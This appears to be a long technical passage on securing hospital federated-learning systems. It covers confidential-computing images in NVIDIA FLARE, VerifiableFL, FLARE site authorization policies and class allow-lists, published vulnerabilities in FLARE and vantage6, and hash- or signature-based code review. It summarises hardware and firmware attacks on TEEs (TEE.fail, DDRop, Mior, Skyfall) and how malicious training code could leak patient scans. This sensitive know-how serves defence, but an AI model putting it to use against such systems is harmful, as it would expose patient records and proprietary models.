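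Choosing who builds the image therefore raises the original dispute again. If the developer builds it, the hospitals have to trust the developer, and if one of the hospitals builds it, the developer has to show that hospital the secret code. An outside organisation could build it if both sides accept one, but somebody would have to pay that organisation and check its work.

### The price of sealing the machine

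FLARE's confidential design does not allow custom code at run time. Somebody has to review and approve all code before it goes into the image, and a job can only select and configure code that is already in the image. The developer could not send the four-line correction for the lung scans with the next job. It would need a review and a new image at every hospital, which adds to the delay. The rule also seems to exclude Flower applications in their usual form, since a Flower job always includes its own code.

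Developers thus have to choose between protecting their code and changing it quickly. The design would be very awkward for a developer whose secret training method still changes every week, as it might early in a project, and it suits a finished method better.

In this design, only the Project Admin can download results, including the shared model and the logs, and a site cannot change that in its own settings. The restriction protects the model from the hospitals, but it also applies to the Lead, who has to ask the Project Admin for a copy. It departs from FLARE's usual principle that each site makes the final decision on its own rules. A hospital that expects a copy of the model in return for its data should get that agreed before it starts the machine.

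The secrecy isn't complete. The hospital can read the application's log, which is unencrypted because administrators need some information when a machine fails. Python's error messages often quote the line of code that failed, so a developer who leaves them on could reveal the secret code a few lines at a time. The hospital's local settings are also outside the encrypted part, because they contain the hospital's own privacy rules. These settings can change how the program behaves, so the developer has to make sure that none of them weakens the protection.

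### What a site can check about a sealed machine

A hospital that runs a sealed machine gives it access to patient records but cannot see what it does with them, because the memory, the program and the outgoing traffic are all encrypted. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can watch the program and open the file it sends. The attestation in step 5 assures the developer that the hospital has not altered the machine, but it doesn't by itself assure the hospital that the developer's code is harmless.

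NVIDIA presents the design as a benefit to data owners too, because only approved, certified code can run on the machine. This is safer for a site than accepting any custom code, but only if the hospital has a say in the approval and can confirm that the image it received contains the code it approved. The signed hash covers only the start-up software. The training code is in the encrypted part, and the hospital doesn't have the key because it could then read the code.

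The hospital could send a representative to watch the build, or ask an independent reviewer to compare the image with the approved code before the builder encrypts it. The start-up software is not secret, so a hospital that gets its components can check it by recomputing the hash.

From outside the machine, the hospital can still decide which records to attach, and it can provide a copy with names and other unnecessary details removed. Its own firewall can show which addresses the machine contacts and how much it sends. If an update should be 102 MB and the machine sends 500 MB, the administrator has a reason to stop it. The firewall would not reveal data hidden inside the update, because the update stays the same size.

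A TEE can also protect the hospitals if the server runs inside it. NVIDIA offers this setup on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each hospital checks the server's attestation before sending an update, and the TEE is meant to prevent the server's operator from reading individual updates. NVIDIA recommends this setup for projects in which the participants may see the training code. For a group of hospitals with an open-source model, it addresses the more serious risk and still lets the hospitals inspect their own machines.

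### Proving what ran without hiding it

VerifiableFL, which extends FLARE, tries to detect changes to the code or the data, but not to keep either secret from the machine's owner. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, and that a site with one stolen signing key can forge its attestations. They add that an attestation made at the start reveals little about what happens in round 40.

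VerifiableFL runs each training step in an environment called an exclave. After each step, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the input data, the code that ran and the result. An auditor links these records into a chain. If a hospital alters its update after training, the hash of what the server received no longer matches the hash of what the training step produced, and the chain breaks. If the hospital runs altered code, its hash is not on the auditor's list. The records also cover the averaging at the server, so the hospitals can have that audited too.

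The auditor needs only a hash of the patient data, not the data itself. With the hash, the auditor can detect that a hospital changed its data partway through training, but not that it used poisoned scans from round one, which a hospital could also do on a sealed FLARE machine. VerifiableFL also cannot stop a site from breaking the rules; it can only make sure that an auditor finds out.

Guo and colleagues measured the cost with four participants over 10 rounds on Azure, with public collections of text and small images. They compared VerifiableFL with FLARE on ordinary virtual machines, and also tested FLARE on confidential virtual machines without the extra records:

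| Model | Task | Slowdown with confidential virtual machines only | Slowdown with VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | Language | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | Language | 4% | Under 10% |
| MobileBERT | Finding disease names in text | 4% | 5% |
| BERT | Finding disease names in text | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 | Images | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | Images | 7% | 11% |

Auditing is cheap. For 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking all the records took 19 seconds and storing them took 162 MB.

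The overhead could be larger for hospital scans than the table suggests. VerifiableFL's protected disk was 62 per cent slower to read than an ordinary one, which matters little for tiny images but more for CT scans. A 52 MB scan that takes about 0.26 seconds to read from an ordinary disk at 200 MB per second would take about 0.7 seconds from the protected one. Whether this slows training depends on how long the GPU needs for each scan.

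The paper's prototype imitates part of the exclave design in software, because real exclaves need changes to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make. This makes the prototype slightly less secure than the proposed system. Even a finished version would not keep a developer's code secret, because the site can read everything in an exclave. It would suit a federation that shares its code openly and is mainly concerned about tampering.

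### Attacks by whoever holds the hardware

TEEs have a particular weakness in a hospital federation. The security model in the AMD primer assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically. In a cloud data centre, the host is a large company with guards and a reputation to protect, but in FLARE's on-premises design the host is the hospital, which is the party the developer wants to shut out.

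Physical attacks, which used to seem too expensive to worry about, can be done with less than $1,000 of equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues did this in *TEE.fail* with second-hand parts, and they cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server that let them sign attestations for machines with no protection at all. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a GPU attestation from a different computer. On AMD's recent server processors, they extracted secret keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine.

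A newer attack costs even less. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that somebody with brief access to a server can install in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's software, as a hospital does on its own machines. The device interferes with confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. On Intel processors, the researchers got a virtual machine with a backdoor to pass attestation as a trusted one.

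The chip makers don't dispute such findings, but they exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that company's position unchanged. After Battering RAM, a similar attack on older memory, SecurityWeek reported that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. That advice is of little use to a developer whose code is on a hospital's machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), removing a major root cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changing the processor hardware, not just updating software.

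*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two attacks, made public in November 2026, that don't require opening up the memory. Both affect AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology in FLARE's design. Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and an add-on device such as a graphics card. A hospital that owns the machine controls all three. The researchers could read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine and make a malicious one pass as harmless. The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, though they tested only one processor model.

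Skyfall requires only control of the hypervisor. Its discoverers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to make the attack easier, though they say a real attacker could do it without the modification. FLARE's design depends on this kind of key, so a hospital that obtained it could decrypt the image and read the code and the starting weights.

Unlike the physical attacks, these two have fixes. AMD lists fixes dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. But the hospital has to install them, and a dishonest hospital has a reason not to. The developer can have the key service refuse machines with outdated firmware. The sample policy in NVIDIA's guide checks only the hash of the start-up software, so a developer who copies it should make sure the service also checks the firmware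 version.

Mior is also a problem for VerifiableFL. Guo and colleagues designed the system to withstand attackers who read secrets from protected memory, but they relied on the hardware to prevent changes to that memory. Mior makes such changes possible on a vulnerable machine.

Even a genuine attestation may not show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client checked a legitimate server but ended up sending its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media does not name FLARE among the affected products, but a federation that relies on attested connections should check whether the finding applies to them.

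A TEE protects the developer's code and model from a curious administrator, and with current firmware it should also stop most intruders who break in over the network. A hospital determined to get at the code could probably do so with some electronics and a skilled engineer's time. Few hospitals are likely to try, given what they would risk if caught, but a developer with a very valuable model may not want to depend on that.

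Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to processors known to be in a secure place, such as a guarded data centre. This would make physical attacks much harder, but the hospitals would have to send their patients' scans to a machine in somebody else's building, which many of them chose federated learning to avoid.

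## How does a site decide whose code may run?

A hospital that trains on its own machines can refuse a job before it starts. In FLARE, the site's administrator sets rules in advance for who may send what, and the site's software applies them to every job that arrives. The rules concern people and organisations, so an administrator can admit custom code from a named developer but cannot admit one version of that code and refuse the next.

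### From one central policy to one per site

Before version 2.2.1, the central server enforced the rules for everyone. NVIDIA's *Authorization* describes a single policy file on the server that sorted the organisations into groups, each with a yes-or-no setting called `allow_byoc`. In its example, one organisation belongs to a "strict" group with the setting off, and another to a "relaxed" group with the setting on.

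A hospital in the strict group could have had no protection, because the setting had no effect unless somebody supplied a checking program and configured the server to use it. If an organisation belonged to several groups, the most permissive one applied. The setting also didn't distinguish the hospital's own researchers from outsiders, so a site accepted custom code either from everyone who could submit jobs or from nobody. The hospital couldn't correct any of this itself because the file was on the server.

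Since FLARE 2.2.1, each organisation has kept its own policy in a file called `authorization.json`, and the FLARE software on its own machines enforces it. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* says the Org Admin can override the default policy that comes with the installation by adding a file to the same folder. Existing sites don't have to edit their files when a new organisation joins, but a site that accepts jobs from any Lead will also accept them from Leads at organisations that join later.

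### Roles, rights and conditions

A site's policy is a matrix of the four FLARE roles and the rights that people in each role have. A right can cover a single command, a whole category of commands, or BYOC. For each combination of role and right, the administrator lists one or more conditions, and a user has to meet only one of them:

| Condition | Who meets it |
|---|---|
| `any` | Everyone with the role |
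| `none` | Nobody |
| `o:site` | Users from the site's own organisation |
| `o:` and an organisation's name | Users from that organisation |
| `n:` and a person's name | That person |
| `n:submitter` | The user who submitted the job |
| `o:submitter` | Users from the same organisation as the submitter |

NVIDIA provides a sample policy. Its main entries amount to the following:

| Right | Project Admin | Org Admin | Lead | Member |
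|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit jobs (`submit_job`) | Yes | No | Yes | Only from the site's organisation or "orgA", or if the user is "john" |
| Include custom code (`byoc`) | Yes | No | Only from the site's organisation | No |
| Manage jobs (`manage_job`) | Yes | Jobs from their own organisation | Their own jobs | No |
| View status (`view`) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart or shut down the software (`operate`) | Yes | Only from the site's organisation | Only from the site's organisation | No |
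| Look at files remotely (`shell_commands`) | Yes | Only from the site's organisation | Only `ls` and `grep`, and only from the site's organisation | No |

When a user gives a command, FLARE goes through the policy in a fixed order:

1. If there is an entry for this command and the user's role, FLARE applies it.
2. If not, FLARE looks for an entry for the command's category and applies that.
3. If there is neither, FLARE refuses.

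For example, the sample policy sets `shell_commands` to `none` for Leads but has a separate entry for `ls`, which lists files. A Lead from the site's own organisation can therefore use `ls`. The same Lead cannot use `cat`, which displays a file's contents, because `cat` has no separate entry and so the `shell_commands` setting applies. A Member can use neither command, because the sample has no entry for that role under `shell_commands` or under either command.

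NVIDIA's sample grants the Project Admin every right with a single `any`, including custom code and remote access to files. A hospital that copies it would accept any program from the person who runs the server, even though it would refuse a four-line correction from an outside developer. The hospital can avoid this by listing the Project Admin's rights one by one.

The policy entries for managing jobs have no effect at a site, because those commands run only on the central server. A hospital can therefore use its policy to decide whether a job runs on its data, but not who downloads the results.

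### The two checks on a job

FLARE checks a job twice, and the sites take part only in the later check:

1. **At submission**, the server checks under its own policy whether the user has the `submit_job` right. If so, it stores the job.
2. **When the job is due to run**, the server and every site involved check `submit_job` again, each under its own policy. If the job contains custom code, they also check the `byoc` right. A job that fails on either right is rejected.

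NVIDIA says it doesn't ask the sites at submission because doing so would make the system more complicated, some sites may be offline, and the list of participating sites may change before the job runs. As a result, a developer can have a job accepted and lose time before finding out that several hospitals have refused it.

### One job at three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C all use the sample policy, and the server's policy lets any Lead submit jobs with or without custom code. A lead researcher at A submits a job to all three hospitals, using only installed components that all three allow. Later the researcher submits the job again with a file of custom code.

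| Site | `submit_job` is `any` | `byoc` is `o:site` | Job without custom code | Job with custom code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Condition met | Condition met | Runs | Runs |
| B | Condition met | Condition not met | Runs | Refused |
| C | Condition met | Condition not met | Runs | Refused |

Nobody checks the `byoc` right for the original job, because it contains no custom code. For the later job, `o:site` compares the researcher's organisation with the site's. The two match only at A, so B and C return an authorisation error. If the job needs all three hospitals, it cannot run. If its settings allow it to continue with A alone, it trains on only one hospital's data, so the researcher gains nothing from the federation.

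This result doesn't depend on what the code does. B and C would reject a harmless correction, and A would accept a harmful program from its own researcher. If a fourth organisation ran the server under the sample policy, the server would also reject the custom code, because the researcher doesn't belong to that organisation.

B's administrator can admit the researcher by changing one entry for Leads:

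```
"byoc": ["o:site", "n:lead@hospital-a.example"]
```

B now accepts custom code from its own Leads and from this one person. If the administrator entered hospital A's name instead, B would accept custom code from every Lead there. Naming one person is safer, but a colleague at A cannot send an urgent correction while that person is on holiday. Either entry covers all later jobs, so the administrator is deciding whether to trust code from the sender that may not have been written yet.

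A site that wants to check something else, such as which dataset a job requests, can add its own checking program. If that program records no decision, FLARE treats this as permission, whereas it refuses a command that has no entry in the policy file. An administrator who writes such a check should therefore test that it stops a forbidden job.

### Who vouches for the sender

A condition such as `o:site` is only as reliable as FLARE's information about where the user works. The Project Admin issues each person and machine a certificate, which is a digital identity document. The Project Admin usually also generates each participant's private key, the secret a holder uses to prove that the certificate is theirs, and sends both in a password-protected "startup kit". A dishonest Project Admin could keep a copy of the private key of a Lead at hospital B and use it to send B custom code that B's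 policy would accept.

Version 2.8.0 reduces this risk. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes an optional procedure in which participants generate their own private keys and send the Project Admin only a certificate request. The Project Admin still approves the requests and could presumably approve one that lists a false employer. NVIDIA accepts that secure identities depend on trust in the people involved. Each site decides for itself whose code may run, but it relies on the Project Admin for accurate information about participants.

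### What "BYOC off" means

A job can be unsafe even if the site refuses custom code. Each component in a job's configuration comes from a class, a named unit of program code. Without a further check, the configuration could name any class installed on the machine, including classes unrelated to training. NVIDIA's example is `subprocess.Popen`, a class in Python's standard library that starts other programs.

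In current versions, a job without custom code can load only the classes on the site's allow-list, which is an entry called `class_allow_list` in the settings file `resources.json`. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.widgets.component_path_authorizer* (2026) shows how the check works:

1. If FLARE has marked the job as containing custom code, the check ends there and every class may load.
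2. Otherwise, FLARE looks for the allow-list. If the site has none, the job fails with an error message.
3. FLARE compares the full name of each class with the entries on the list. If no entry matches, it refuses to load the class.

The check also covers components nested inside other components in the configuration, even several levels deep, so a developer cannot use nesting to get a forbidden class past it.

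A missing list is most likely after an upgrade, because NVIDIA warns that startup kits from before this feature may lack one. At such a site, jobs without custom code fail if they build their components from the configuration, even though they are the less risky kind. Jobs with custom code still run for anyone who holds the `byoc` right.

An administrator in a hurry might follow the error message's suggestion to add entries such as `nvflare.` to the list, or to enable BYOC for jobs that load custom code. The entry `nvflare.` would allow every class in FLARE, far more than the list NVIDIA supplies with new installations allows. Enabling BYOC would turn off the check for all jobs with custom code.

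The 60 classes on the supplied list cover averaging and other ways of combining results, summary statistics, finding records that several sites have in common, and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees. NVIDIA deliberately left out classes from machine-learning libraries for models, optimisers (which calculate how the parameters change at each step) and schedulers (which adjust the step size during training). None of the 60 trains a neural network at a site.

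With BYOC off and only the supplied list, the six hospitals could compare the average age of their patients but could not train the lung-scan model. To train it, each hospital would first have to install the necessary classes, review them and add them to its list. Turning BYOC off also blocks code already on the machine if nobody has listed it.

An administrator can list classes one at a time or allow a whole package with an entry that ends in a dot. For PyTorch, a machine-learning library, `torch.optim.` would allow all its optimisers and `torch.` would allow the entire library. Package entries save work, but they allow classes that nobody at the hospital has looked at.

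The check compares names, not the code behind them. If an administrator installs a new version of a listed class, it passes whatever has changed. A hash would reveal the change. A listed class may also contain a security flaw. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* mentions a vulnerability at the sites, since fixed, in the tree-based version of XGBoost, whose components are on the supplied list. NVIDIA calls the allow-list a baseline and says it doesn't replace reviewing jobs or restricting what they can do on the machine.

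Skipping the check when BYOC is on makes sense because a developer who can send a Python file can start other programs from that file, without using the configuration. But skipping it leaves a hospital with no built-in way to accept one custom file while holding the rest of the job to the allow-list. The hospital would have to write its own component checker, which FLARE allows.

### Permitted algorithms in vantage6

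Vantage6, an open-source platform for federated learning, sets different limits on what code may run. The software at each site, called a node, fetches requests from a central server and runs each one in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and libraries. The algorithm arrives as an image, a package with everything the container needs. The node can check whether the image is on a list of permitted ones before running it.

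A vantage6 administrator therefore approves a complete program, including its model and optimiser. A FLARE administrator approves individual parts, and a developer can combine the approved parts in new ways without asking again. The vantage6 approach makes it clearer what the site has agreed to, but the administrator has a much larger package to review.

### Flaws in the permission software

The software that enforces these rules can have flaws. OSV's *GHSA-vc3v-ppc7-v486* (2023) describes one in vantage6. A site's list of permitted algorithms is meant to protect it when it cannot trust the server, but in some circumstances a node didn't check whether an algorithm was on the list. An intruder who had taken over the central server could create those circumstances and make the node run an algorithm that the site had never permitted.

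NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in FLARE on 28 April 2026. The more serious one affects the Dashboard, the website where participants register and download their startup kits. According to NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an attacker without an account could get past its permission checks. Because the Dashboard issues credentials, the attacker might obtain an identity that a hospital trusts. The hospital's policy would then admit the attacker even though it was working as written.

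NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes the other flaw, which was in the part of FLARE that decodes messages. According to the release notes for 2.7.2, the flaw let an authenticated participant run any Python code on the central server. A dishonest hospital could have used this to read the other hospitals' parameter updates before they were averaged, or to change the average. The other hospitals' policies could not have prevented this, because the code would have run on the server.

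| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What it permitted | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vantage6, permitted-algorithm check | Control of the central server | Running unlisted algorithms at the sites | 7.2 (High) | 4.1.2 |
| FLARE, message decoding | Access as a participant | Running code on the central server | 8.8 (High) | 2.7.2 |
| FLARE, Dashboard | A network connection to it | Bypassing permission checks | 9.8 (Critical) | 2.7.2 |

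The three severity ratings differ only in the access an attacker needs beforehand. The vantage6 flaw scores lowest because the attacker must already control the server. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because the server usually belongs to someone else and the hospital cannot see how well it is protected.

In the records for the two FLARE flaws, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of either. The assessment dates from 29 April, one day after publication, so it provides little evidence about what happened later.

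A hospital can upgrade FLARE on its own machines, but it depends on the Project Admin to upgrade the central server. An upgrade can interrupt training. NVIDIA's *Migration Guide* explains that the later move from 2.9 to 2.10 requires shutting down the server and that jobs don't resume afterwards, so the Project Admin has to let them finish first or abort them. Many Project Admins would probably delay the upgrade if a model were in round 900 of 1,000.

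## Can a code review show that code is safe?

A code review can find harmful code, but it cannot prove that a program contains none. Unlike the `byoc` right, however, a review lets a hospital approve one version of the code and have its machines reject all others.

The machines recognise the approved version by its hash, or fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. There are $2^{256}$ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to write a harmful file with the same hash as a harmless one. Approval then works like this:

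1. The developer sends the code to the site.
2. Somebody at the site reads it and approves or refuses it.
3. If they approve it, the site's software stores the hash.
4. Before each run, the software recomputes the hash of the file it is about to run.
5. If the hash is on the site's list, the code runs. If not, the software refuses it until somebody has reviewed the new version.

In the lung-scan project, the four-line correction changes the file's hash, so all six hospitals have to review the file. If somebody later adds a fifth line that copies out scans, the hash changes again and the hospitals' machines will not run the file. But if that line was already there during the review and the reviewer missed it, the machines will run it in every round.

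### Training plan approval in Fed-BioMed

Fed-BioMed is an open-source framework for federated learning in hospitals, developed mainly at the French research institute Inria. Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues (2023) describe its version of the procedure, called training plan approval, in *Fed-BioMed*. A training plan is the developer's code for the model, the training routine and the loading of the data. If a site turns approval on, its software runs only plans the site has approved and checks the plan's hash at every training run.

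The researchers tried this at three French hospitals, which trained a model over 40 rounds to outline the prostate on MRI scans. If the software checked once per round, each hospital's single review was followed by 40 automatic checks. The trial used public scans and measured how well the model trained, so it provides no evidence on whether a reviewer would have caught harmful code.

Cremonesi and colleagues expected "insufferable delays" if every small change needed approval, so they let the developer keep some settings outside the approved code, as arguments. For example, the code may contain a dropout layer, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and take the share to switch off as an argument. The developer can change that share without a new review, within the range the site accepts. If the lung-scan code had taken slice spacing as an argument, the correction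 might not have needed a review.

It is less clear who at a hospital should review the code. Inria's *SP16-ITEM02*, a planning note for the feature, gives the task to clinicians, who would view the requested plans on a screen and approve or refuse them. Clinicians can judge whether a study should use the hospital's records, but few could find a line in a training routine that steals data. A convenient screen doesn't solve this problem and may encourage people to approve code they can't understand.

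### FLARE's event handler

FLARE has no ready-made review procedure of this kind, but since version 2.3.2 a site can build one. FLARE raises an event called `BEFORE_BUILD_COMPONENT` just before it creates each component of a job. The site can install an event handler, a piece of its own code that reacts to the event and can stop the job. The sample handler that NVIDIA published works as follows:

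1. It loads the hashes of the files that the site has approved.
2. It computes the hash of the job's configuration file for the sites and looks for it on the list.
3. It does the same for every Python file in the "custom" folder.
4. If any hash is missing from the list, it raises an error and the job stops.

The check has to come before FLARE creates any component, because creating a component already runs some of the developer's code:

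```python
class SimpleTrainer:
    def __init__(self):
        print("This runs when FLARE creates the trainer.")

    def train(self, scans):
        print("This runs when training starts.")
```

The constructor, `__init__`, runs when the trainer is created. If the hospital checked the file only when training started, any harmful line in the constructor would already have run. Python also runs lines outside any function or class when it loads the file, so the hospital should check the file before loading it.

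NVIDIA presents the handler as a demonstration, and a hospital shouldn't copy it unchanged. In its "playground" mode, the handler checks only jobs with "too-curious-data-scientist" in their name and lets all others through. It also keeps one list of hashes for all jobs, so a developer could combine a configuration approved for one study with a Python file approved for another, even if nobody has reviewed the two together.

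When the hospital approves the corrected lung-scan code, the hash of the faulty version stays on the list, so the hospital's machine would still accept the faulty code if somebody sent it by mistake. The hash doesn't show which version is newer, so the hospital has to delete the old entry itself. It would also do better to approve one hash for the whole job than one for each file.

### What a matching hash proves

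A matching hash proves that the site is about to run the file it approved. It doesn't prove that the file is harmless. It also says nothing about whatever the file uses from outside, which for a training program includes at least three things:

- **Settings.** A developer who raises the number of passes over the data from 5 to 500 leaves the code unchanged but may make the model memorise more about individual patients. Fed-BioMed lets sites override some training settings for this sort of reason.
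- **Libraries.** The approved code may contain the line `import torch`, which loads whichever version of PyTorch the site has installed. If an update to that library contains harmful code, the hash of the developer's file stays the same.
- **Starting weights.** The server sends new weights every round, so no hospital can approve them in advance. Manipulated weights can make even ordinary training code leak secrets, as in the *Loss Landscape Poisoning* experiment.

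A hash also protects a party only if that party can trust whoever computes it. *Enhancing Trust by a Keycloak-Flower Integration for Federated Machine Learning* (Morhart, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for the reverse problem, in which the server needs to check that a site has not altered the code. The site's machine computes the hash of its own file and sends it to the server, which connects only if the hash is correct. This catches an outdated or accidentally edited file, but a dishonest site could send the expected hash and run different code. The confidential hardware described earlier is an attempt to prevent this.

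### Approving whole packages

If a site approves a complete package instead of just the developer's file, the hash also covers the libraries. *MRI-based and metabolomics-based age scores act synergetically for mortality prediction* (2024), a study that trained on brain scans through vantage6, used this approach. The project's developers wrote the algorithm image and verified it together. Developers at each institution then helped the data owners examine which datasets the image read and which results it sent to the server. Finally, each owner decided whether to add the image's SHA-256 hash to the list on its own machine.

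This is better than asking a clinician to read Python, because a programmer explains what the code does and the owner decides. It also takes a lot of work. NVIDIA's post on the event handler argues that a hospital could open such an image and review its files, but that this is impractical at scale. The study shows that a small group of institutions can manage the work, but it doesn't show whether a federation of 100 could.

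Some software will remain outside even a complete package. According to *Multi-Cohort Federated Learning Shows Synergy in Mortality Prediction*, the published version of the study, the team had to extend vantage6 itself so that it could use the institutions' computing clusters. A change to those extensions would not show up in the algorithm image's hash.

### Signatures in the Personal Health Train

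A hospital's list of hashes records which files it approved. A file can also carry a digital signature, which anyone with the signer's public key can check to confirm who sent or approved it. The Personal Health Train, the approach behind the travelling analysis programs described earlier, relies on signatures because several parties handle each program.

In the German version, PHT-meDIC, the central service that builds the package calculates

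$$H = \text{hash}(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{algorithm} \,\|\, \text{query} \,\|\, \text{route} \,\|\, \text{session number})$$

where the double bars mean that the items are joined end to end. The query determines which patient data the program receives, and the route lists the hospitals it will visit. The developer signs $H$ with a private key, and the central service adds its own signature. Before running the program, each hospital checks the signatures and confirms that the underlying software comes from a list of trusted base images. A developer cannot get approval for a query about 50 patients and then change it to 50,000 without producing a different $H$.

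The signatures don't replace the review. De Arruda Botelho Herr and colleagues assume that each hospital manually reviews the algorithm and the query. But in their procedure, the hospitals accept the study proposal before the developer uploads the algorithm, so a hospital that treats this acceptance as its review has approved code it has never seen.

*Advancing healthcare through data* (2024) describes a related project, BETTER, in which a hospital administrator normally has to permit each program but can set programs with certain characteristics to run automatically. This saves time, but it brings back the weakness of approving a type of code instead of a specific version.

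The systems differ in how much they check before a run:

| System | What the site checks | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-BioMed | The training plan's code | Arguments, libraries and starting weights |
| FLARE's sample handler | The sites' configuration and the Python files in "custom" | Libraries, other files in the job and starting weights |
| vantage6, as used in the brain-scan study | The complete algorithm image | The input to each run and the software around the image |
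| PHT-meDIC | Algorithm, query, route, sender and base image | Results carried over from earlier hospitals, which have their own signatures |

### Who should review the code

If every hospital reviews every version itself, a large federation repeats the same work many times. Flower uses the example of 100 hospitals that train a medical-imaging model together. With 10 versions of the code, they need 100 × 10 = 1,000 reviews. If they all accept one reviewer's decisions, they need 10. At four hours per review, that is 4,000 hours compared with 40.

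Flower rejects both arrangements. It argues that 100 separate reviews are only as secure as the weakest one, and that a single authority, like Apple with its App Store, forces everyone to trust it. Flower instead offers app verification on Flower Hub, its site for sharing federated-learning programs, where each hospital chooses which reviewers to trust. The feature was in preview as of May 2026.

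Flower's *Sign Hub Apps* describes how a reviewer signs a program. The reviewer registers a public key with Flower and runs a command that downloads a particular version of the program and unpacks it for inspection. The reviewer then types "SIGN" and provides a private key. The signature covers the program's hash and the time, and Flower Hub displays it on the program's page. A hospital lists the reviewers it trusts, and its machine runs only programs that at least one of them has signed.

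The command records only that somebody typed "SIGN", so a reviewer can sign code without reading it. Developers can also sign their own programs, so a hospital that lists the developer as a trusted reviewer has no independent review. Anyone who steals a reviewer's private key can sign in that reviewer's name. Reviewers register their keys in their Flower accounts, so a hospital relies on Flower to match each key to the right person unless it gets the key directly from the reviewer.

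Fed-BioMed's developers had thought of a simpler version of Flower's shared review. Inria's *training plan validation : show TP hash on GUI* proposes that the screen for reviewing a training plan should display the plan's hash. One reviewer could then send the hash to the other sites over a secure channel, and each site could check it against the plan it had received and decide whether to trust the reviewer.

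Vantage6 has a separate application called an algorithm store. The vantage6 *Overview* lists a guide for administrators who want to deploy one, so a federation can run its own store instead of depending on a shared one. How far a hospital can rely on the algorithms in a store depends on who may add them and who must approve them first.

### What a reviewer's mistake costs

A shared reviewer saves work, but one mistake can then affect every hospital. Suppose that any reviewer overlooks harmful code one time in ten, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If a developer sends one harmful version to 100 hospitals, the arrangements compare as follows:

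| Arrangement | Reviews for 10 versions | Chance that the harmful version runs somewhere | Hospitals affected on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital reviews for itself | 1,000 | 99.997% | 10 |
| One shared reviewer | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Two shared reviewers, who both have to approve | 20 | 1% | 1 |

On average, 10 hospitals run the harmful code whether they review it separately or share one reviewer. With separate reviews, the number is close to 10 almost every time, while with a shared reviewer it is usually zero, but one time in ten it is all 100. In that case, if each hospital lost about 50 CT scans in a single parameter update, as Li, Ayache and Delingette estimated was possible, the federation would lose about 5,000 scans in one round.

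Flower's point about the weakest review is therefore right for the federation as a whole, since at least one hospital will almost certainly let the code in. It is less convincing for a hospital with good reviewers, because its patients' records don't become easier to steal when another hospital does a poor review. Separate reviews have another advantage that Flower doesn't mention. About 90 hospitals would find the harmful code, and if they could warn the others quickly, those hospitals might stop it before the first round finished.

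The best arrangement in the table is two shared reviewers, which requires only 20 reviews. Real reviewers would do worse because their mistakes are not independent: a line that looks innocent to one programmer will probably look innocent to another. But a federation that saves nearly 4,000 hours could pay for specialists to spend days on each version, which most single hospitals could not.

### How reliable reviewers are

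The figure of one mistake in ten is invented. Neither NVIDIA's post nor Flower's announcement reports how often reviewers catch harmful training code or how often they mistakenly reject harmless code. A hospital would need both rates to judge how much to trust an approval.

False alarms matter because harmful code is presumably rare. Suppose that one version in 1,000 is harmful, and that a scanning program flags 95 per cent of harmful versions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged version is really harmful is

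$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

or about one in 54. A project with 10 harmless versions would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. After dozens of these, a busy administrator may start to wave flagged code through, and then the scanner protects nobody.

The kind of harm also affects how easy it is to find. Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, can search for commands that open network connections, start other programs or write files. Training code seldom needs to contact an unknown address, so a human reviewer also has a good chance of noticing an attempt to do so.

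Code that hides scans in the parameter update is harder to recognise, because it looks much like ordinary training. A reviewer has to understand the mathematics well enough to see that lines like those Gong and colleagues added serve no medical purpose. Detection rates on known examples will also tend to overstate how well any reviewer, human or automatic, would detect a new attack, because an attacker can adapt the code to the review.

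A test run can reveal faults that reading misses. The site can run the code on artificial records and see whether it starts, which files it opens and what it returns. But a program can behave differently with real records, so passing a test, like passing a review, does not prove that the code is safe.

### AI-written code

AI increases the amount of code to review but shortens each review. Suppose a developer with an AI assistant produces 100 versions instead of 10, while AI tools cut the time per review from four hours to 20 minutes. If 100 hospitals each review every version, the total review time falls from 4,000 hours to about 3,300. The hospitals would save little time, although the developer would have a much better-tested model.

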